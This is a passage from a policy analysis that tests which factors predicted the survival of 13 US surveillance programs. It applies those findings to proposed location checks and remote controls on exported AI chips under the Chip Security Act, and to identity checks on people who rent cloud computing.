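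In the tests below, a program counts as having survived if officials or firms still use it at something like its intended scale. Six of the 13 programs survived: the wiretap law, the 2001 bank checks, Secure Flight, the germ licences, BioWatch and DNA screening. A factor unrelated to survival would sort six or seven of the 13 correctly on average.

### The factors one at a time

*Who is watched.* Three of the eight programs that watched the general public survived, as did three of the other five. Predicting survival from this factor alone gives the right outcome for eight of the 13 programs, which is a little better than guessing. The strongest counterexample is the 1994 wiretap law, which survived although it covers everyone with a telephone. Whether companies or the people watched do the work looks like a more useful distinction than the size of the group. In all three survivors that watch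 the public, a company does the work, and the people watched provide at most a name, a birth date or an identity document. Clipper needed people to buy something, and the ownership law made owners file reports themselves. However, the 1998 bank rule also relied on companies and failed.

*Whether people can refuse.* Compulsion also separates the survivors from the failures in eight cases. But the ownership reports, which were compulsory for about 32 million companies, are nearly gone, while DNA screening lasted as a voluntary practice. Refusal hurt programs that needed people who saw no benefit in taking part, such as Clipper's customers or the airlines that would not give CAPPS II their passenger records. DNA suppliers had their own reasons to take part.

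Knowing who paid for a program correctly predicts whether it survived in seven cases, which is no better than guessing. Taxpayers paid for BioWatch, which survived, but they also paid for Total Information Awareness and the Policy Analysis Market, which did not.

*Legal basis.* Whether a program had a statute with no expiry date matches its outcome in ten cases. The most damaging exception is the law requiring companies to report their owners. The Treasury used its power to grant exemptions to end reporting by U.S. companies, and the foreign companies still covered have to report only their non-American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). A statute protects only the minimum it requires, so the protection depends on its wording. A March 2025 executive order, which Lawfare quotes, told officials to eliminate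 whatever no statute required at the U.S. Agency for Global Media and several other agencies, as far as the law allowed, and to cut the rest to the legal minimum.

If survival were judged by legal authority rather than by use, the ownership law would count as a success and this factor would sort 11 programs.

*Who described it first.* Sponsors gave the first account of all six survivors, and this factor correctly sorts nine programs into survivors and failures. But the White House was also the first to describe the Clipper chip, and a year later most people opposed the chip when it was described to them. Speaking first may also result from political support rather than create it, because a program with supporters in Congress usually begins with hearings and a bill.

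*Results.* Having at least mixed evidence of success correctly sorts 11 programs, the most of the seven factors, but it is probably the least informative factor. Programs that officials cancelled before they ran could not produce results, so the evidence is largely a consequence of survival. The pattern is much weaker among programs that ran for many years, and BioWatch and the chemical plant rules are both exceptions to it.

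*Political Learning from Rare Events* offers one explanation for how an agency can survive a poor record. Ending an agency is irreversible and replacing it costs money, so politicians have reason to wait even when they are disappointed.

Political parties may also agree that an agency has failed but disagree about what to do with it. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, gives the example of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender involved in a scandal over outside influence on its loans. Congressional investigations in 1950 and 1951 convinced both parties that its lending policy was faulty. Democrats wanted to put it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

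Crisis, the seventh factor, sorts nine, but it needs evidence from a larger set of cases and comes after the studies that supply it.

### Combinations

Several earlier cases suggest that a program is more likely to survive if it watches a narrow group, somebody can bear the cost, and some firms gain when the same rule binds their competitors. DNA screening fits this pattern well, since large suppliers want a mandate that would also bind their competitors. The germ licences meet the first two conditions.

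The chemical plant rules fit all three and lapsed. Firms that like a rule can help defend it from repeal, which takes a majority and some effort, but they are less able to get it renewed.

The two bank schemes come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same banks would have done the work both times. But the second version covered their competitors, was backed by an act of Congress, involved fewer questions and came after the September 11 attacks. These four things changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

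Eric Patashnik, the political scientist whose estimates of program mortality appeared earlier, has also studied why policies last in other fields. In his Niskanen Center interview he says policies last longer when they create supporters with a stake in them, lead firms or consumers into investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents. He sees thinly spread benefits combined with large, concentrated losses as a warning sign. He gives more weight to organised groups than to opinion polls from the time of passage.

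The wiretap law closely matches the third point, because it exempted online services and its sponsors negotiated terms with EFF. The ownership law matches the warning. Owners had to file at once, while the public's gain from fewer anonymous shell companies was small per person and lay mostly in the future. The 1988 Medicare reform had followed the same pattern. The IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts that elderly people protested at paying premiums immediately for benefits they would get later, and Congress repealed the reform.

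Princeton University Press's summary of Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* makes a stronger claim, that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and put a new one in its place. None of the 13 programs did this, unless the growth of bank compliance departments counts.

*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) reaches a related conclusion from only four cases: the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Endowment for the Arts. Only the arts endowment survived, and the article attributes its survival to the lively network of groups around it. The chemical industry's failure is a fair objection, though the chemical companies needed Congress to act, whereas the arts groups had to stop it from acting.

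### How much chance alone could explain

The thirteen cases are a small sample, and fewer than thirteen are independent. The bank and airline schemes each take up two rows. Total Information Awareness and the Policy Analysis Market came from the same Pentagon office, faced opposition from the same senator and ended in the same summer. Counting each of these pairs once leaves ten programs, six alive and four dead. A split of five and five is close to that and makes the arithmetic easier.

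Take a factor that has no influence on survival and happens to be present in five of the ten programs. There are 252 ways to choose which five. How many programs the factor sorts correctly depends on how many of its five fall among the survivors:

| Survivors that have the factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways this can happen | 1 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| Programs sorted correctly | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

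If five of ten programs survived and five of the ten had a given factor, an analyst who finds the factor in four or five survivors will say that it helps. An analyst who finds it in one or none will say that it hurts. Either conclusion will fit at least eight of the ten programs. These results make up 1 + 25 + 25 + 1 = 52 of the 252 possible arrangements, so a factor unrelated to survival would look this predictive about 21 percent of the time.

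With seven independent factors, the chance that at least one looks impressive is 1 − (200/252)⁷, or about 80 percent. The chance that at least one sorts all ten programs perfectly is about 5 percent. The factors overlap, since a program with a statute can usually compel people, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. Trying combinations raises them again, because seven factors make 21 pairs and 35 triples.

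The coding also leaves room for judgment. Fourteen of the 91 entries have question marks, and someone who wanted a particular answer could move several scores by a point or two. The four-year cut-off for a crisis is arbitrary and happens to exclude the chemical plant rules, which Congress created five years after 2001.

The choice of cases is a worse problem than the arithmetic, because more careful counting won't fix it. Clipper, Total Information Awareness and the betting market are on the list because their failures became famous. Dull programs that nobody attacked are mostly missing, and so are secret ones. The public may hear about secret programs only if internal documents reach journalists, as happened with the remains of Total Information Awareness and the NSA's call-records collection.

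Including secret programs that survived would change the results, since many of them presumably watch the general public without a law that plainly says so. Adding just five such programs to the first table would erase the apparent advantage of watching a narrow group, because the survival rate for programs that watch the public would rise to 8 of 13 (62 percent), compared with 3 of 5 (60 percent) for the others.

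### Larger studies of agencies and programs

Political scientists have counted the deaths of federal bodies in much larger samples, and their answers depend heavily on what they counted.

Herbert Kaufman started the argument in 1976 with a book that asked whether government organisations are immortal. He compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 had ended, about 15 percent of the 1923 group. Lewis points out that this method misses every agency that was created after 1923 and ended before 1973. A list of security programs that leaves out forgotten ones has a similar bias, but all the agencies missing from Kaufman's count had ended.

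Lewis used the government's own manual, which lists abolished agencies. Of 426 created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He prints this as 62 percent, but the division gives 59, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His other findings concern the yearly risk of ending:

- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.
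- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67 percent.
- A swing from one party's control of both Congress and the White House to the other's more than tripled it.

Lewis defines death broadly, counting an agency as ended if its name, location and functions changed, even if its staff carried on. He notes that Congress usually moves an abolished agency's work elsewhere. Total Information Awareness similarly ended as a program while some of its work continued elsewhere.

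*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied the 2,059 programs mentioned earlier rather than agencies, and its results on changes of party point the same way as Lewis's. Patashnik puts the chance of outright termination at about 1 percent a year, and about 15 percent of programs die within 20 years. That is far below Lewis's share, partly because it does not count mutations as deaths.

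Repeals of whole laws follow a similar pattern. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a collection of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which were most likely when a majority party was ideologically united and had spent a long time in the minority.

Some of Lewis's results have not held up in other research. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, examined 63 federal organisations created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those created by law had lived 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other traits. Expiry dates had no significant effect either. Organisations with one lived 22 years on average, against 30 for those without, but only 11 had one, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.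 Boin and colleagues speculate that an expiry date may protect an organisation for a while, because opponents see no point in attacking something that is about to end. The chemical plant rules lasted nearly 17 years under an authority that Congress first granted for three.

These samples only partly match the security cases. Lewis left out individual programs and small offices, and Berry and colleagues started from programs that Congress had already enacted. Neither study would include the 1998 bank rule or the betting market, because officials dropped both before they took effect. The published death rates therefore apply to established programs, and a proposal in its first months of publicity probably faces a much higher risk.

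### Crisis as an explanation

Mass-casualty attacks create political pressure to "do something" (Birkland 2009). Six of the 13 programs, including the revived bank identity checks, began within four years of an attack their sponsors cited.

Crisis also seems to help programs survive, since four of those six are still running, compared with two of the other seven. But two of the four, the 2001 bank checks and Secure Flight, were narrower second attempts, so their better design could be the reason. Total Information Awareness still lost its funding two years after the attacks, and CAPPS II ended within three.

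The larger samples don't show that organisations created in a crisis last longer. Of the Depression-era organisations that Boin and colleagues studied, 54 percent were gone within 12 years, compared with 49 percent of Lewis's agencies, most of which were created in calmer times. LegBranch reports that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war. Lewis found that agencies were about two and a half times as likely to end in a given year during wartime, which he attributes to presidents reorganising the government to fight.

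Unlike a depression or a war, though, terrorism has no clear end, which may be why the germ licences and BioWatch have outlasted the alarm that produced them. Two programs are too few to settle that. The safer reading is that a crisis supplies the votes to create or revive a program, and other factors decide how long it lasts.

### The factors that stand, in order of confidence

1. **Whether the program needs a new decision to continue.** Clipper needed each customer to say yes, the 1998 bank rule needed final adoption, CAPPS II needed a favourable audit and the chemical plant rules needed a renewal by a set date. All six survivors carry on unless somebody takes the trouble to stop them. (BioWatch's yearly money comes in a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.) This sorts ten of the 13, a score that deserves little weight because the factor itself came out of studying these cases. The confidence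 comes from the individual histories, which show where the missing decision stopped the program. The exceptions are Total Information Awareness, the betting market and the ownership reports, where someone with power over the program chose to end or shrink it.

2. **A change of party in power.** This has the best statistical support, from hundreds of agencies and about two thousand programs. Few of the 13 cases illustrate it. The ownership reports are the clear example, and the federal condition on DNA orders came out of a change of president stricter than before. It is a good guide to the general risk and a poor one to any single program.

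3. **A statute of its own.** Lewis's agencies and ten of the 13 programs point the same way, while the New Deal organisations leave the matter open. A statute stops officials from quietly dropping a program. It does much less if it gives them a broad power to make exemptions, or if it has an expiry date.

4. **A regulated company between the state and the people watched.** Telephone companies, banks, airlines and DNA suppliers all absorbed work that would have annoyed the public. It seems to help when the companies already do something similar and their competitors have to do it too. The evidence is four or five cases and a plausible mechanism, with the 1998 bank rule against it, so this is only somewhat more likely than not.

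5. **A narrow group watched.** The public record leans slightly this way, and a handful of undisclosed programs would be enough to reverse it.

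## Location checks and other controls built into AI chips

Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips end up. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has likened controls built into chips to the Clipper chip. The comparison fits some of these controls but not others, because knowing where a chip is gives much less power over it than being able to switch it off.

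### Five kinds of control

An on-chip governance mechanism is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware (the software that runs inside the chip) that reports on or limits how or where people use the chip. Most proposals fall into five types.

The first, signed proof of a chip's identity and state, is already a standard feature. Each of Nvidia's main data-centre chips since the H100, announced in 2022, carries a private key that is installed at the factory and meant never to leave the chip. On request, the chip signs a statement of which firmware it is running. Nvidia vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a genuine, unmodified chip produced the statement. The feature exists so that a firm renting a chip can confirm that the cloud company can't read its data.

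A location check builds on that signature by measuring how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

Renewable licences would go further by making a chip slow down or stop when its signed permission expired. Some of the technology exists, since Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence, but no leading maker has announced an AI chip that requires a renewable licence.

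Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so limiting the links between chips can hinder it. Nvidia sold chips with a crude limit of this kind in China after the export rules of October 2022. Its A800 was an A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and it stayed legal until officials rewrote the rules a year later. A subtler proposal would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, to prevent anyone from assembling smuggled chips into a large cluster.

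With usage metering, a chip would keep a record of its work that its owner could not alter, so an inspector could tell whether someone had used the chip for a large training run. Data-centre software already reports how busy each chip is, but the owner controls that software.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed proof of identity and state | In products |
| Location check | In use, as software that the customer installs |
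| Usage metering | Ordinary monitoring in products; researchers have tried parts of a tamper-proof version |
| Limits on linking | Slower links sold in 2022 and 2023; fixed groups are a proposal |
| Renewable licence | Proposal for AI chips |

In 2021 Nvidia designed some gaming cards to slow down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, because miners were buying up the stock. Nvidia soon accidentally disabled the limit on one card with a faulty software release, and by mid-2022 miners had a program that removed the limit entirely. Any limit on a chip may be similarly vulnerable if the chip's owner has a strong reason to break it.

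### How a location check works

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The time sets a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server's request, the signal has travelled at most about 800 km there and back, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server. Each millisecond of reply time adds about 100 km to the maximum distance.

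A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. He can't make it seem nearer by replying early, because he doesn't know in advance what number the server will send. He also can't have a computer next to the server reply instead, because only the chip has the key.

A distance limit based on the speed of light in fibre can be too low, because radio signals in air travel about 300 km per millisecond, roughly 50% faster. Some trading firms already pay for microwave links to get this extra speed. Over a perfect radio link, a 4-millisecond round trip could reach a chip 600 km away. A cautious operator would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time.

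How much this matters depends on the place. Suppose the aim is to show that a chip is not in China:

| Server in | Nearest part of China to rule out | Reply needed, by fibre | Reply needed, allowing for radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Sanya, about 2,000 km | under 20 ms | under 13 ms |
| Hanoi | The border, about 130 km | under 1.3 ms | under 0.9 ms |

Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 100 km away, reached by 200 km of cable with 2 milliseconds of processing, would answer in 4 milliseconds, which would show only that it was within 400 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that is easily enough to rule out the chip being in China. It is not enough for a server in Hanoi, because the Chinese city of Nanning is less than 400 km away.

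Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Bamba Gueye and colleagues tested this on ordinary internet machines and in 2006 reported a median error under 25 km in western Europe and under 100 km in the United States. Later claims of much finer accuracy have not held up well. In 2023, Omar Darwich and colleagues repeated a method with reported errors of less than a kilometre, and their typical error was tens of kilometres. No owner was trying to cheat in any of these tests, but the results suggest that the method can usually place a chip in the right country if there are enough servers nearby and the border is not too close.

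The location check is secure only if each chip's key stays secret. Anyone who extracted a key could use a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Even an accurate check would show only the chip's location, so it would not reveal that someone in China was using the chip over the internet.

### The bill, the summons and the Clipper argument

Senator Tom Cotton, who later co-sponsored the DNA screening bill, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group then introduced a House version. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two phases. Location verification would become mandatory within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study further mechanisms, such as tamper protection or ways to throttle a chip, and could require them within two years. Commerce could also monitor how buyers used exported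 chips.

The bill applied to chips in the export-control categories for advanced computing, which BIS defines mainly by total processing performance (TPP), roughly operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800 in 2023, and Nvidia's H100 scores nearly 16,000. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the bill would require exporters to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip had ended up in the wrong place or that someone had disabled its security function. Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions. The center thinks the bill would create new weaknesses in American chips.

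The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed to meet US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the H20. They also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext.

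Five days after the summons, Nvidia argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a hardwired control creates a single point of failure that hackers would find. It cited Clipper, from the 1990s, as evidence. Nvidia accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as those that find a lost phone. It objected to functions that the owner cannot see or turn off, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

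The flaw that Matt Blaze described in the Clipper chip in 1994 let users keep the encryption while shutting out the police, but it did not let strangers listen. Nvidia was slightly off when it wrote in its post that researchers had found flaws in the chip that could let malicious parties tamper with the system. The equivalent for AI chips is an owner who fakes a chip's location, which would make the control useless without exposing anyone's data.

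The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the bill in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates untested. According to Rehman, the new version changed the deadline to one year and allowed the "chip security mechanism" to be physical, such as periodic on-site audits or inventories, with Commerce choosing the method. Rehman objects that regularly scheduled inspections give people time to move things, which is why nuclear inspectors use short notice. Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that the choice of methods avoids mandating one technology and protects data centres deliberately kept off the internet, where a timed reply is impossible.

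The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supported the bill, citing $2.5 billion in smuggled chip sales. In June, six companies that track international shipments signed a letter supporting it, according to NBC News reporting summarized in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The companies would presumably gain business from the bill.

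According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review in November published a claim by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, that Nvidia had privately admitted it could track its chips. The claim is one side's recollection, but Nvidia's announcement later that month supports his main point.

### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 as optional software for monitoring a data centre's equipment, and it now covers more than 100,000 chips. It estimates location from data sent by the servers and from the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers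 to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In 2025 a company official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free and that the change matters most to firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there would have to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

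This somewhat weakens the 2025 argument. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, so it is not a hidden backdoor, but it is no longer optional for the neoclouds. In practice, Nvidia now largely agrees with the bill's supporters on location, and is far from them only on controls that would limit or stop a chip.

The software runs on a large scale, on 100,000 chips, but that does not show that it catches smugglers. Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, so the software covers a few percent of them at most. The customers who run it are also the ones least likely to be smuggling.

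Smugglers will not run the location-check software, so an inspector would have to look for chips that fail to report. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 million exported chips should report, 20,000 of them have been smuggled, and 5 percent of the legitimately held chips fail to report at any time because of repairs, power cuts or isolation from the internet. The inspector would then have 49,000 legitimately held chips to rule out while looking for the 20,000 smuggled ones.

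- Silent and smuggled: 20,000
- Silent and honest: 980,000 × 0.05 = 49,000

About 29 percent of chips that failed to report would be smuggled, compared with about one real target in every 3,000 alarms for Total Information Awareness. Chips also sit in racks by the hundred, so one visit can settle many cases. The estimate holds only if nearly every exported chip has to report, which favors a law over one company's policy.

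Site visits still matter because inspectors can notice when a customer is reluctant to show them something. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine certain boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

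### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act is moving through Congress alongside two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. According to a July 2026 note reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, all three would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. China protested, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

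By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Opponents then tried to keep the chip measures out of the final compromise. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked for a "clean" bill without them (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Nvidia had succeeded with this approach in 2025, when it lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act.

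Nvidia was in a much weaker position in December 2026. House members had just questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. They asked partly about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given her confidential information and that Nvidia had followed the export rules, but he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

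Scott had endorsed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and his was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal reports that the act would tell Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the looser wording of March seems to have survived. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, who backs all three bills, described the aim as a tag on every chip that leaves the country.

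As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the compromise text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* includes only H.R. 8800, the House version.

### Is it Clipper again?

| | Clipper | Location check | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials gain | What people say on the phone | Where a chip is | Power to stop a chip |
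| Buyers | People who wanted privacy | Data-centre operators abroad | The same |
| Alternatives | Many, some of them free | Few | Few, but buyers would look harder |
| Who holds the secrets | Two federal offices | Each chip holds its own key | Whoever can send the command |
| Open or hidden | Announced, with a secret algorithm | Announced, and visible to the customer | Depends on the design |

The largest difference between Clipper and location checks is what officials learn. Clipper's keys opened private conversations, while a location check gives officials the location of a machine that the exporter has already declared. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Some owners do have reasons for secrecy, such as military customers, or cloud companies that would rather not show Nvidia the exact size of their fleets. Fleet Intelligence also gathers more than location, and *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter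 außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, advised German firms on what to clarify with their cloud providers. If officials began collecting data on what the chips were computing, the comparison with Clipper would become much fairer.

Clipper failed mainly because buyers had alternatives. AT&T sold the same telephone without the chip, and PGP was free. The chip bill would bind every American exporter, so a buyer in Malaysia could not escape it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. Buyers could still turn to Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line, but American limits on chipmaking equipment have held down Huawei's output, and its chips need different software, which makes switching slow and costly. If Huawei could supply Southeast Asia and the Gulf in quantity, a tracking requirement would give buyers there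 another reason to switch, although probably a weaker one than price or performance.

China can refuse the chips, and in 2025 it more or less did. That does little harm to the program, which is meant to keep advanced chips out of China anyway. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. The American makers' fear is better founded for India, the Gulf states and Europe, where customers are supposed to have the chips and might come to see them as tools for American spying.

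The government kept copies of Clipper's keys, which a thief could have used to listen in on calls. A location check doesn't require anyone to keep a copy of the chip's key. A thief who stole the maker's signing key could invent chips that don't exist or forge answers for real ones, which would defeat the check but expose no customer's data. The database of chip locations is a more conventional target for hackers. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, nobody should assume that a list of the world's AI chips would stay private, and the list would help a government choose targets for sabotage.

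Clipper's buyers had to trust a classified algorithm, whereas the timing method for checking a chip's location is public and simple enough to check with a calculator. Nvidia also said in 2025 that it would publish the source code for the part of its software that customers install. A detailed requirement from the Commerce Department could still include undisclosed elements.

A location check is closer to the 1994 wiretap law than to Clipper in that it puts a duty on a few large suppliers, who can't easily refuse, and barely changes what the product does for the buyer.

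### Why remote disabling is different

A kill switch, or a licence that officials could decline to renew, would give the government no information, so strictly speaking it would not be surveillance. Nvidia's argument is strongest against these controls. A stolen command key could stop thousands of chips at once, including some in hospitals and air-traffic systems, both of which Nvidia mentioned. Honest customers would also lose their computing power if an outage or a political quarrel stopped the licensing office from renewing their licences.

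Supporters can answer that a switch deters smuggling only if it has consequences, and that designers could split the key among several holders or have chips slow down instead of stopping. These designs reduce the danger from a stolen key, but they do nothing for an allied government that worries about Washington's own use of the switch, and the chips would have to sell to allied governments and their companies. The May 2025 bill left this question to a study. Combining the location check and the switch in one law would expose the location check, which has few determined opponents abroad, to the opposition the switch attracts.

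### What the earlier programs suggest

The strongest factor in whether the thirteen programs survived was whether they needed a new decision to continue. The defence bill passes every year, and if the final text has no expiry date, its chip measures would then stand until repealed, with no further decision from Congress. But the March version needs Commerce to act first, within a year, and only "to the maximum extent practicable". The White House missed its own deadline for the DNA screening framework by more than a year.

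A change of the party in power looks less dangerous to this program than usual, because Republicans and Democrats both sponsored the bill. The more likely threat is a president of either party who wants to sell more chips. Like the company-ownership law, the statute would protect only the program's required minimum from such a president, and that minimum may be a periodic inventory.

The two weaker factors are both favourable. Chipmakers and cloud firms would do the work, and Nvidia, which has already started, now has some reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule. The controls would monitor a small number of data-centre operators, most of them foreign and unable to vote.

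If Congress passes the measure in roughly its March form, exporters will probably still have to account for the chips they export in five years. It is less certain that they will have to use checks built into the chips, because Commerce could accept paperwork and occasional visits, which exporters would find easier. If officials ever required remote disabling, the requirement would probably not last.

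Several things would change this forecast:

- **An expiry date or a broad power to exempt** in the final text would make the measure much more fragile.
- **A public break of the check**, for instance a smuggled cluster that had been reporting from Singapore for a year, would revive the industry's claim that it can't work. It might also lead Congress to ask for stronger hardware, so the direction is hard to call.
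- **Expansion from location to usage data** would bring in cloud customers as opponents, including American ones.
- **A ban on the software by a friendly government**, or its refusal to admit inspectors, would matter far more than China's objections have.
- **Plentiful Chinese chips** outside China would give buyers the choice that Clipper's customers had.

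## Identity checks on those who rent computing power

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, while an engineer in Hangzhou uses it over the internet. Chinese companies have remotely rented a great deal of computing power on chips that American rules forbid them to buy. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025, channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

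Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence before data centres abroad can supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed countries. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers. Officials had been trying to get cloud companies to do something similar since January 2021.

### What a cloud company would check

A full know-your-customer check for computing power would resemble a bank's. At sign-up, the cloud company would ask for a legal name, an address and a means of payment. A business would also say where its headquarters are and who ultimately owns it. The cloud company would then compare the answers with company registers and government lists.

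The detailed questions would start only above some threshold of use, so a student who rents one chip for an afternoon would give little more than a payment card number. Above the threshold, the company would watch for warning signs, such as a change of owner, logins from an unexpected country, or several small accounts that share a card. It would keep records, report what the rules required, and refuse customers who would not answer its questions.

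Most of this does not involve reading customers' data. A cloud company owns the machines and bills for their use, so it already has a good deal of information:

| What the company can see | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | Whether the customer has passed a threshold |
| Traffic between the rented machines | Training of one large model, which needs constant exchange among chips |
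| Power use over time | Weeks of steady full load suggest training; a daily rise and fall suggests a service answering users |
| Login addresses and payment details | Where the users are, and whether separate accounts belong together |

These signals are suggestive at best. A weather simulation can look much like the training of an AI model. A customer can divide its work among several cloud companies, or run useless calculations at night to hide a daily pattern. A cloud company cannot tell from power and traffic what a model is for, and customers who use the privacy features of recent Nvidia chips can stop it from inspecting the computation.

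### Attempts from 2021 to 2026

President Trump signed the first order on the subject on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names, attacked American targets from them and disappeared within hours.

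The Biden administration kept the order but took three years to publish the proposal, in January 2024. The proposal would have required each cloud company to collect a customer's name, address, payment source, e-mail, telephone number and internet addresses, and to keep them for two years after the account closed. Each company would also have had to certify its procedures to Commerce every year and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A company cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, so Americans would have had to answer questions too. Cloud companies objected to the cost and expected foreign customers to move to providers in other countries. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025.

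Biden's October 2023 order on AI also required owners of very large computing clusters to tell the government where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers. Developers of the largest models had to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

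The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), published five days before that change of president, was far more ambitious. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions meant to speed up sales to places that raised no security concern. In practice it sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost nothing, and everybody else faced quotas. The standard quota was about 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, though data-centre operators that met security conditions could get approval to buy more. The rule also covered some model weights.

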